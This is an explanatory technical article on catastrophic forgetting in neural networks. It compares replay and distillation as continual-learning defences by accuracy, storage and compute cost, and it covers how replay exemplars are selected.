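# Data replay and distillation as defences against forgetting in neural networks

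## Forgetting, and the two ways to guard against it

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. If a network that can tell cats from dogs then trains only on photographs of cows and horses, it will usually learn to tell cows from horses but no longer recognise a cat. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to train networks on new material in stages without this loss. Two common defences are replay and distillation. Replay stores old training examples and mixes them into the new training. Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the old network and trains the updated network to reproduce what the copy does, without storing any old examples.

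The blunt alternative is to retrain from scratch on all the data, old and new. Practitioners often do this despite the computing cost, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. For a large language model the cost is usually too high, so developers fine-tune instead, meaning that they continue training an existing model on new data. This brings back the problem of forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

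### Why new training overwrites old abilities

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which holds most of the layers, turns an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector. A final layer then computes one raw score per class, called a logit, by multiplying the feature vector with a set of weights belonging to that class. The softmax function turns the logits $o_1, \dots, o_N$ into probabilities that sum to one:

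$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_i e^{o_i}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is $-\log p$ of the correct class. Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs is given its first photograph of a cow, and its logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 each for cow and horse. The probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the loss is about 2.5. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces this loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The gradient is therefore about 0.61 for the cat logit and −0.92 for the cow logit, so training on this photograph pushes the cat logit down and the cow logit up.

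That step is correct for a photograph of a cow, but when the training data contains only cows and horses, every example pushes "cat" down and none pushes it up. The step subtracts a small multiple of the cow's feature vector from the weights for "cat", which lowers the cat logit for a real cat in proportion to the overlap (dot product) between the two animals' feature vectors. Cats and cows share fur, legs and ears, so this overlap is large. The same gradients also change the feature extractor, so the old final-layer weights receive features they were not fitted to.

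Hinton and co-workers expected some forgetting but underestimated it, guessing in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Three years later, McCloskey and Cohen tested a network on addition. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network learned 17 addition facts involving the number one perfectly, then began on 17 involving the number two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was 0%. People forget gradually under similar conditions, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic.

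The same network can learn both sets of examples if they alternate during training, as van de Ven and colleagues stress in their 2024 chapter, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. In sequential training, the loss has no term that rises as the network loses its old ability, and replay and distillation each add one.

### Three settings, one of them much harder

How much forgetting matters depends on what the network must do afterwards. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three cases in *Three types of incremental learning*. In task-incremental learning, the network is trained on cats and dogs, then on cows and horses, and at test time it is told which pair a photograph comes from, so it only has to choose within that pair. In domain-incremental learning, the answers stay the same but the inputs change, for example from cats and dogs by daylight to cats and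 dogs at night. In class-incremental learning, the network is trained on the two pairs in stages and must then choose among all four animals without being told which pair the photograph comes from.

Class-incremental learning is the hardest setting because the network must distinguish between classes it never trained on together. A network can keep its cat–dog boundary and learn a perfect cow–horse boundary, yet still have no boundary between cat and cow. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call this inter-task confusion. They distinguish it from recency bias, the tendency to predict recently learned classes too often, which results from the one-sided pushing described above. They also found a simple partial remedy for a network that keeps no old examples, which is to compute the softmax over the new classes only, so that training on cows no longer lowers the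 score for "cat". This markedly reduces forgetting but doesn't teach the network to tell cats from cows.

In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues measured the gap. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten stages of ten classes each, and ran the same methods in all three settings. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the stages.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
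|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, no defence | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Distillation, using only the new images | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All data at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the network is given the stage, distillation does as well as training on everything and slightly better than replay. Without this information, distillation falls to about half the accuracy of training on everything, and replay does much better than distillation. Reported success at "continual learning" may refer to any of the three columns, so a paper's setting is worth checking before its score. These networks were small, with convolutional layers trained beforehand on similar images and then frozen, and the replay buffer held a fifth of the training images, which is a large share. The ordering of the methods is more informative than the absolute numbers,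 which are now out of date.

### Replay

Replay restores the alternation that sequential training removes. The trainer keeps some old examples, called exemplars, in a buffer and adds the loss on them to the loss on the new data. Cats now appear alongside cows, so training pushes the cat logit up as well as down, and the network has to find features that separate the two. Robins explored this in 1995 under the name rehearsal. He also tried pseudorehearsal, which doesn't use the old data. He fed random patterns to the old network, recorded its outputs, and trained the new network to give the same outputs for the same patterns. This worked reasonably well on simple problems, but random noise is a poor substitute for photographs, and later researchers turned to stored images or to separate networks that generate them.

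*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to specialised subjects, describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. In nearly every test in the 2022 comparison, plain replay, which simply adds the loss on stored examples, beat two more elaborate ways of using the same store.

### Label distillation and feature distillation

Distillation began as a method of compression. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Caruana and collaborators and trained a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one. A network that learns these probabilities learns something about how the classes relate. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being mistaken for a carrot. In continual learning, label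 distillation uses a frozen copy of the network from before the update as the teacher. The student starts as the same network and learns the new classes while matching the teacher's scores or probabilities for the old ones.

A teacher network's outputs on pictures of cows can help preserve a student's knowledge of cats, and an experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows how far this effect can go. They trained a small network, the student, to match a large one, the teacher, on examples that included no handwritten 3s. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When they raised only the constant added to the logit for "3", the errors fell to 14. The student had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits, and most of its errors came from setting the overall score for that class too low.

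However, all those digits came from the same source. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) tested distillation on tasks that each shuffled the images' pixels in a different fixed order, so that new inputs bore no resemblance to old ones. They used Learning without Forgetting, which matches the teacher only on the new inputs. Even when the network was given the identity of each task, its average accuracy was 70%, compared with 82% for a network with no defence against forgetting.

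Feature distillation trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations, at one or more layers, instead of its final answers. This protects information that the old classes never needed but a later task might. It also constrains the student more, since many different sets of activations can lead to the same answer and only one of them matches the teacher's.

### Reference points and measures

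A continual learning score means little without reference results to compare it with. The usual lower reference is plain fine-tuning, which trains on the new data with no defence against forgetting. The usual reference for the best achievable result is joint training on all old and new data at once, shown in the bottom row of the table above. A third reference freezes the feature extractor after the first stage or after pre-training and trains only the part on top of it, which prevents the features from either drifting or improving. A method that trains all layers together (end-to-end training) should beat this third reference to justify the extra effort, but it does not always do so. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-100, freezing the pre-trained layers gave similar or better results for every method compared.

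It also takes more than one number to describe accuracy. The invented results below are for two networks, each learning three groups of ten classes in a class-incremental setting. Each entry is the percentage accuracy on one group at the end of a stage.

| Network | After stage | Group A | Group B | Group C | All classes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 1 | 90 | – | – | 90 |
| Flexible | 2 | 68 | 82 | – | 75 |
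| Flexible | 3 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Rigid | 1 | 90 | – | – | 90 |
| Rigid | 2 | 88 | 62 | – | 75 |
| Rigid | 3 | 84 | 56 | 40 | 60 |

Average incremental accuracy is the accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the stages. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) uses it as its main measure. Both networks score (90 + 75 + 60) / 3 = 75, and their final accuracy is also the same.

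The flexible and rigid networks differ in how much they forget. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting on each old group as the network's highest past accuracy on that group minus its current accuracy, then averages this over the old groups. The flexible network lost 90 − 40 = 50 points on group A and 82 − 60 = 22 on group B, an average of 36. The rigid network lost 6 points on each.

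New-class accuracy is the accuracy on each group straight after the network learns it, averaged over the stages, as in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025). The flexible network averages (90 + 82 + 80) / 3 = 84, and the rigid one averages (90 + 62 + 40) / 3 = 64. Including stage 1 raises both averages, because no defence is active yet. Over stages 2 and 3 alone, they are 81 and 51.

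Definitions of these measures vary enough to make results hard to compare between papers. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) weights each group by its number of classes, while others count every group equally. If a network scores 80% on 50 early classes and 50% on 10 later ones, the weighted average is 75% and the unweighted one 65%. The weighted average therefore favours a network that hardly learns anything after its first stage. A low forgetting score can also make such a network look better than it is, because a network can't forget a group it never learned. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which is how far a network's accuracy on the newest group falls below that of a network trained jointly on all the groups. If a jointly trained network reached 88% on group C, the flexible network's intransigence would be 8 points and the rigid one's 48.

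The two invented networks sit at opposite ends of a trade-off between stability, which is keeping old abilities, and plasticity, which is the capacity to acquire new ones. A defence that improves one often weakens the other. Researchers disagree somewhat about how strict the trade-off is. Marek and colleagues argue that it depends on whether the loss contains a signal to retain old behaviour and whether the network has spare capacity. They took two small English–Spanish models and trained them further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated before this training. The model first trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter improved its Spanish with no loss of English. The other had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and was close to its capacity, so it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

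### The choice between them

The choice of defence depends first on whether old examples can be kept. A robot may lack the memory to store them, a hospital may have to delete its scans, and the developer of a language model may never have had the original training data. If examples can be kept, replay leaves every layer free to change, because the loss on the stored examples penalises only changes that worsen performance on them. Replay also presents old and new classes together, so the network can learn to tell them apart. If examples cannot be kept, the trainer has to preserve what the layers already do and decide how strictly to do so. Matching the teacher's outputs leaves the inner layers some freedom, matching its activations leaves less, and freezing the feature extractor leaves none. Each step protects the old abilities more but leaves less room to learn features that only the new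 classes need.

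## What each defence stores, computes and costs

Replay uses disk space between updates and adds training examples during them. Distillation uses no extra disk space between updates, but during an update the trainer must run a second copy of the network or keep a record of its outputs. Of these resources, disk space costs most developers the least and computing time the most.

### Storage for an image classifier

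A CIFAR-100 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three one-byte colour values, so it takes 3,072 bytes. A buffer of 2,000 exemplars, a common size in research, takes about 6 MB. Researchers usually crop photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, to 224 × 224 pixels. Each uncompressed crop takes 150,528 bytes, and 20,000 take about 3 GB.

Training takes up disk space beyond the buffer itself. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, point out that most methods also store all the new images while learning from them. When a network learns ImageNet in ten stages of 100 classes, this raises the total from 3 GB to about 22 GB. Distillation needs the new images too, so this extra storage applies to both defences.

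The teacher's memory use can also be measured in stored images. ResNet-32, a small image classifier, has 463,504 parameters of four bytes each. A CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so one copy of the network takes as much memory as 603 images, hence the title of *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A ResNet-18, with about 11.2 million parameters, takes as much as 297 ImageNet images. With 100 classes, storing a teacher therefore takes as much memory as about six extra exemplars per class for ResNet-32 and three for ResNet-18. Newer networks are larger. *Forget About It* (2025) puts a ViT-Base, an image transformer with 86 million parameters, at 172 MB with two bytes per parameter, which is room for about 1,140 uncompressed images.

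Researchers often describe distillation as storing no data, but it needs the teacher during each update. The trainer can then delete the teacher, because the updated network will serve as the teacher next time. Between updates, the trainer has to keep only the deployed network, whereas replay also requires keeping the buffer for as long as training might resume.

The trainer can avoid keeping two networks in memory during the update by first running the old network once over the new images and recording its scores. For 5,000 new images and 50 old classes, these scores take up 1 MB at four bytes each. Random cropping and flipping make this harder because each recorded score applies to only one version of an image.

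### More exemplars or more networks

Zhou and colleagues also used their exchange rate to determine whether it is better to use memory for exemplars or for extra frozen networks. DER, a method from 2021, keeps the feature extractor from every past stage and adds a new one for each new stage. It beat replay by ten points or more in its original tests, but those tests didn't count the memory for its stored networks. Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same total memory and let replay use its share for exemplars. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, plain replay could then keep 7,431 images, while DER kept 2,000 images and ten networks. The table gives average incremental accuracy in per cent.

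| Test | Total memory | Plain replay | iCaRL (replay with distillation) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 stages of 10 classes | 23.5 MB | 70.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 stages of 5 classes | 41.2 MB | 70.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 10 stages of 5 | 756 MB | 61.0 | 65.9 | 76.4 |

On CIFAR-100 the advantage of stored networks almost disappears, and with 20 stages it reverses. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it remains large, probably because large photographs take up a lot of memory relative to the network, so giving up a network makes room for only three more of them per class. When memory was very tight (7.6 MB on CIFAR-100), DER had room only for tiny networks and did worse than the methods that relied on exemplars.

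This comparison doesn't test distillation without exemplars. It also counts only one network towards iCaRL's memory, although iCaRL also needs a teacher network during training. Including the teacher in the same memory budget would leave room for 603 fewer exemplars, a minor loss from the 7,431 at 23.5 MB but about 30% of the 2,000 at 7.6 MB.

### Storage for a language model

Language models are far larger than image classifiers, but text takes far less space than images. A token takes about four bytes, so a billion tokens of old training text take 4 GB. A teacher with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 16 GB, as much as four billion tokens. Many replay buffers are much smaller than the teacher. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), about 100 examples for each of 15 tasks took roughly 3 MB.

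Recording the teacher's outputs takes far more storage than recording the tokens, because a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At four bytes per probability, each position takes 513,024 bytes, compared with four for the token itself. The table shows the totals for a billion tokens. The prices are based on $25 per terabyte per month, just above the cloud price that Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) quote in *Forget Forgetting*.

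| What the trainer stores | Bytes per token | Total | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 4 | 4 GB | $0.10 |
| The teacher's weights | – | 16 GB | $0.40 |
| The 100 largest probabilities at each position | 600 | 600 GB | $15 |
| The teacher's final activations | 8,192 | 8.2 TB | $205 |
| All probabilities | 513,024 | 513 TB | $12,800 |

The storage in the last row becomes impractically large at the scale of pre-training. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) calculates that two trillion tokens would need just over an exabyte, or a million terabytes. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) gives 128 petabytes for one trillion tokens, which corresponds to one byte per probability.

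Developers therefore either run the teacher live or record a small part of its output. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and a student of about 3.2 billion parameters. They recorded the teacher's 100 largest probabilities at each position in one pass, then removed the teacher. Peak memory on the graphics processor (GPU) fell from about 103 GB to 78 GB and the time per training step fell from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds, while the training loss was almost the same. Sixteen gigabytes is very little disk space, but a live teacher occupies GPU memory, which is much scarcer.

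Comparing over the whole vocabulary also uses GPU memory, because it requires a student score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Ryskulov and colleagues cut peak memory further, to 58 GB, by processing the text in chunks and discarding each chunk's scores. On passages of 32,768 tokens, the chunked calculation needed 128 GB, while the ordinary one would have needed about 250 GB, more than their GPU had.

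### What a shortened record loses

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, show that the loss can miss differences between student and teacher when the trainer records only the most likely tokens. Suppose the teacher gives its top four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which leaves 0.20 for all the others. A student gives the same four tokens 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which leaves 0.60. Trainers commonly rescale each list to sum to one, which turns both into 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The loss is then zero, even though the student gives the unrecorded tokens three times as much probability as the teacher does.

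The same happened in training. With 256 recorded tokens per position and no other loss, a student of Llama 3.1 8B ended with 7.8% of its probability outside the recorded set, compared with 2.2% for the teacher. A student trained on the full probabilities ended at 4.7%. Adding the ordinary loss on the correct next token cut the gap between the two students to about a quarter. Ryskulov and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by not rescaling. Their loss therefore pushes the probability of every unrecorded token towards zero, which is a small error when the recorded tokens cover nearly all the probability.

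The harm from storing only some of the teacher's token probabilities depends on what the developer measures. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, using recorded probabilities for only 15 of about 152,000 tokens at each position. The student's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, did not fall, but its full probabilities moved further from the teacher's. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the choice of teacher and student affected the result more than the number of recorded tokens, at least when the student trained on fixed text.

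All these experiments compress a large model into a smaller one. In continual learning, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so its unrecorded probabilities match the teacher's at first, but a rescaled loss does nothing to keep them that way. This calls for caution because the student in the experiment with the missing handwritten 3s learned that digit from the kind of small probabilities that a short record leaves out.

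The fourth row of the table describes an exact alternative. A language model computes its scores by multiplying its final activations, 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, by a fixed output matrix. A trainer who records the activations and keeps the matrix, which takes up about 1 GB, can rebuild every probability during training. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek does this. In their own tests, the method did better than a record of 1,024 tokens for three of five teachers, with the same storage or less. It did worse for the other two, but so did a live teacher with full probabilities, so the stored activations weren't the cause.

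Feature distillation is harder to record when it matches many layers, so a live teacher is usually more practical in that case. Storing the activations of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would take about 262,000 bytes per token, half as much as the full probabilities.

### Counting computation

Training on an example takes a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a backward pass takes about two, so training on 3,000 new examples takes about 9,000 units. Distilling from a live teacher of the same size adds one forward pass per example, which brings the total to about 12,000. Replaying 1,000 old examples instead adds about three units each, for the same total. Distilling on the new data therefore takes about as much compute as replaying one old example for every three new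 ones.

Recording the teacher's outputs saves compute only if the trainer uses each example more than once. Over ten passes through the data, training takes 40 units of compute per example with a live teacher and 31 with recorded outputs. Over a single pass, both take four units, unless several training runs share the record. Ryskulov and colleagues chose recording partly because they could use the same record for many experiments.

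The compute that replay adds depends on how much of the buffer the trainer uses. The last of ten stages on CIFAR-100 has 5,000 new images and 90 old classes. If every pass covers the whole buffer, 20 exemplars per old class add 1,800 images, or 36%, which is close to the compute a live teacher adds. With 400 exemplars per old class, each pass covers 41,000 images, more than eight times the number of new images. The trainer can cap the added compute by drawing a fixed number of old images per batch.

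For language models, the same count can be converted into dollars. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a forward pass alone takes two. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 107 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor if it sustains 125 trillion operations per second. Cho and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at just over $30 an hour. At that rate, replaying a billion old tokens on one of the eight processors costs about $400 each time, while storing them costs ten cents a month. A teacher's forward pass over a billion new tokens costs about $130.

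These additions can use up the computation that continual learning is supposed to save. Harun and colleagues counted how many times each method ran a backward pass on an image while learning the last 900 classes of ImageNet in nine stages. Training a ResNet-18 once from scratch on all 1,000 classes took 115 million backward passes. Of the methods that combine replay with distillation, iCaRL took 80 million, BiC 120 million and WA 133 million. The count leaves out the teacher's forward passes, so all three needed more computation than these figures show. A single run from scratch is the right comparison only if nobody needs the network before the end. Retraining from scratch after each of the nine stages would take about 5.4 times as much computation as the final run alone, far more than any of the three methods.

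### Distillation and replay at equal compute

Research has paid more attention to storage than to computation. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, examined 77 papers from four recent conferences and found that all but three limited the number of stored examples. More than half didn't mention how much computation their methods needed.

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) let every method store all past images but fixed the number of training steps, because compute cost far more than storage. Storing the whole of CLEAR, a large dataset for continual learning, cost at most 6 cents at Google's rate of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A single training run on it, with about 300,000 steps on an A100 at $3 an hour, cost around $100.

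They started from a ResNet-50 that had already learned the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and tested it on three streams of images, each in 20 stages:

- 1,000 further ImageNet classes arrived a few at a time, 60,000 images per stage.
- The same images arrived in random order, so that every stage mixed the new classes.
- Photographs of landmarks arrived in the order in which people had uploaded them, 29,000 per stage.

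In the two ImageNet streams, the network also had to retain the original 1,000 classes, whose 1.2 million images remained available. Each stage allowed 400 training steps of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images. By the fifth stage, this covered 40% of the stored data. The landmark stream allowed 100 steps per stage.

The baseline drew its batches from all stored and new images, with equal numbers from each class, and used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The distillation methods used the same batch sampling and added one of four losses for matching the teacher. To offset the compute used by the teacher's forward passes, they ran for two thirds as many steps (267 instead of 400, or 67 instead of 100). The table compares the baseline with the best-performing kind of distillation, by accuracy averaged over the stages.

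| Stream | Plain sampling | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes in stages | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| New ImageNet classes in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Landmarks by upload date | 35.7 | 26.4 |

Distillation did worse than plain sampling on all three streams. Even on the original 1,000 classes, where distillation should help most, plain sampling did as well or slightly better. Prabhu and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of training steps, and their further tests on the landmark stream support that explanation. The network trained with distillation was 11.4 points behind with 40 steps per stage, but 3.9 points behind with 400, enough for roughly one full pass over the stored images. Plain sampling still did better when the stream was divided into 50 or 200 stages.

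The two-thirds rule gives distillation somewhat too few steps. It assumes that a teacher pass takes half the compute of a training step, whereas the count above makes it a third. On that count, distillation should have received three quarters of the steps, or 300 instead of 267. The extra 12 per cent might have closed the one-point gaps on ImageNet, but is unlikely to have closed a nine-point gap on the landmarks.

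The study's more important limit is that its distillation methods also trained on stored images. It shows that a teacher adds little when the old images and their labels are available and computing time is limited. It doesn't show how well distillation works without the old images.

Some other methods spent half their compute choosing which stored images to train on, and they did worse than methods that picked at random. Freezing all but the last layer reduced the compute per step enough for the network to take three times as many steps, but on the landmarks it still finished 23.7 points behind full training. Starting from a network with much more pre-training reduced that gap to 9.5 points.

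### What a larger buffer buys

In a 2025 study, Cho and colleagues examined the effect of increasing the buffer size. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in ten stages and compared plain replay with three methods that add distillation. Two of these, BiC and WA, also correct recency bias. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Exemplars per class | Plain replay | iCaRL | BiC | WA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
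| 20 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 53.7 | 61.3 |
| 80 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 200 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| 400 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

WA leads plain replay by almost 13 points with 20 exemplars per class, but plain replay is ahead of all three with 400. The larger buffer holds 40,000 images in 123 MB, which costs well under a cent a month to store, so storage prices alone give no reason to stop at 20. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-100, where plain replay trailed WA by 11 points at 20 exemplars per class and led it by one point at 600.

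However, training took longer as the buffer grew, and the network became worse at learning new classes because old images made up more and more of its training data. Cho and colleagues found the same shift when they trained a small Llama model on eight language tasks in sequence. They conclude that developers with ample storage should worry less about forgetting and more about plasticity and GPU time.

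### When storage really is the limit

A device that has to learn on its own cannot rely on cheap cloud storage. Verwimp and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images from people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling. Learning inside the robot would avoid this, but the robot has little memory and a slow processor. Phones, headsets and other wearable devices have the same problem.

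Distillation can be more demanding than replay on such a device. Keeping a ResNet-18 teacher running takes 45 MB of working memory and a third more computation, while a replay buffer of the same size holds 297 raw images, or many more compressed ones, and can sit in slower storage. Recording the old network's scores on the new images avoids having to keep that network in memory. Energy also matters on very small devices, where moving data in and out of memory can use up to 99% of the energy budget, according to Verwimp and colleagues.

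Rules about data can forbid replay even when a developer has the storage and compute for it. A hospital may face a deletion deadline, or its patients may have consented to one use of their scans but not to indefinite storage. A small buffer doesn't solve this, because keeping 20 scans per class breaks a deletion rule just as keeping 500 does. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* acknowledges that its 3 MB buffer is unusable where privacy rules forbid keeping raw examples, and suggests synthetic examples as a possible substitute. Where the rules cover only some of the data, a developer can still replay the rest.

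Sometimes the old data are unavailable. The developers of most open-weight language models do not release the training text, which they may regard as a trade secret. Companies also lose datasets, or their licences to use them expire. In all these cases the old network is still available and can act as a teacher.

The usual reply to the privacy argument is that deleting the data does not remove it from the weights. Verwimp and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Haim and co-workers reconstructed training images from a trained network. Deleting a buffer still has some value, because a thief who copies a stored buffer gets every image intact, whereas reconstruction takes effort and may recover only part of the data. Distillation does not protect against reconstruction, and it makes it harder to get the network itself to forget the deleted data, because it trains each new version to behave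 like the one that learned from that data. If a patient's scan must be removed from the model as well as the disk, retraining from scratch without it may be the only dependable method, and the hospital can do that only if it still has the other patients' scans.

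## Setting up replay and recognising its failures

To set up replay, a trainer decides which old examples to keep, in what form, and how to mix them with the new data. A poor choice can go unnoticed, because the loss on the stored examples often stays low while the network forgets the rest of the old data.

### Choosing exemplars

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniformly random sample of a stream of unknown length. The first *K* examples fill the buffer's *K* slots, numbered from 0 to *K* − 1. After that, when a new example arrives after *n* others, the trainer draws a random whole number *r* from 0 to *n*. If *r* is less than *K*, the new example replaces the one in slot *r*. Otherwise the trainer discards the new example.

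The new example therefore enters the buffer with probability *K*/(*n* + 1). Each earlier example was in the buffer with probability *K*/*n* and avoids replacement with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so its chance of still being there is also *K*/(*n* + 1). After all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, each has a 4% chance of being in a buffer of 2,000. The rule needs no class labels or stage boundaries, so it also suits text. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) applies it to fixed-length chunks of text, alongside a ring buffer, which holds only the most recent chunks.

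A random sample can leave some classes out of the replay buffer. If 85 equally common classes share 85 slots, about 37% of them will have no exemplar. With three slots per class, this falls to about 5%. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in training on four image benchmarks. The networks trained on each new image once, with ten replayed images added to every ten new ones. Reservoir sampling worked best except when the buffer held fewer than about three exemplars per class. With one per class on CIFAR-100, it scored 3.5 points lower than a method that reserved a slot for every class.

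The tests included three methods that reserved memory slots for each class. One kept the latest images of each class, another the images nearest to cluster centres, and the third the images nearest to the class average. All three scored within half a point of one another, so having an exemplar for each class mattered much more than which image it was. However, these tests were task-incremental, so the network never had to distinguish between classes from different stages.

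*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) uses a rule that keeps the classes balanced without fixing the number of slots per class in advance. When the buffer is full and an example arrives from a class with less than its fair share, it replaces a random example from the class with the most stored examples.

Herding chooses exemplars whose average feature vector is close to the average for the whole class. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, run it at the end of each stage, while all the images of the new classes are still available. They first compute the class mean $\mu$ of the feature vectors $\varphi(x)$. They then pick exemplars one at a time, and the *k*-th pick is the image that brings the average of all the picks so far closest to the mean:

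$$p_k = \arg\min_x \left\| \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big(\varphi(x) + \sum_{j<k}\varphi(p_j)\Big) \right\|$$

The invented example below has five cat images with two features each and a class mean of (3, 3). The last three columns give the distance between the class mean and the average of the picks if the trainer adds that image next.

| Image | Features | As first pick | As second pick | As third pick |
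|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 1.00 | – | – |
| B | (5, 4) | 2.24 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
| C | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.71 | – |
| D | (2, 5) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| E | (3, 1) | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

Herding picks A, then C, then B. Image E is closer to the mean than C is, but C lies on the opposite side of the mean from A, so the average of A and C is closer to the mean than the average of A and E. Real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and iCaRL scales each one to length one.

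The order of the picks matters later, when the trainer has to shrink the old sets without access to the original images. A buffer of 2,000 holds 40 exemplars per class after 50 classes but only 20 after 100. With herding, the trainer deletes from the end of each list. If the cat set has to shrink to two exemplars, the trainer deletes B and keeps A and C, which are still a good pair.

More elaborate selection methods bring modest, uneven gains. Yang, Feng and Chan (2022), in *A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning*, compared eight ways of choosing which stored images to replay at each step. Almost all reached about 87% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 40.9%, and no method won on every dataset. The slowest took more than three times as long as the fastest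 method other than random choice. *Gradient-matching coresets for continual learning* (2021) reports that its selection method beat reservoir sampling, but the gain was smaller in ordinary replay than when a new network was trained on the buffer alone. Choosing at random while guaranteeing each class a place in the buffer is therefore a sensible default, and herding is most useful when the classifier relies on class averages.

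### Raw inputs, stored features or condensed examples

Raw images are the most flexible data to store, because the trainer can run them through the whole network again and update every layer. Stored features take less space. The trainer runs an old image through the lower layers once, saves the resulting activations, and later feeds them into the upper layers. If the lower layers have changed since then, the saved activations are out of date, and the upper layers train on inputs they will never receive again. Rebuffi and colleagues stored images for this reason. A trainer who wants to store features has to freeze the layers below them.

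In *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) stored compressed features for replay instead of raw images. They trained a whole ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, then froze everything except the last three layers, which hold about 45% of the parameters. The frozen layers turn an image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. REMIND cuts each vector into 32 pieces and replaces each piece with the one-byte index of its closest match in a list of 256 typical pieces. Each image then takes about 1,570 bytes, so 959,665 compressed images fit in the space of 10,000 raw ones.

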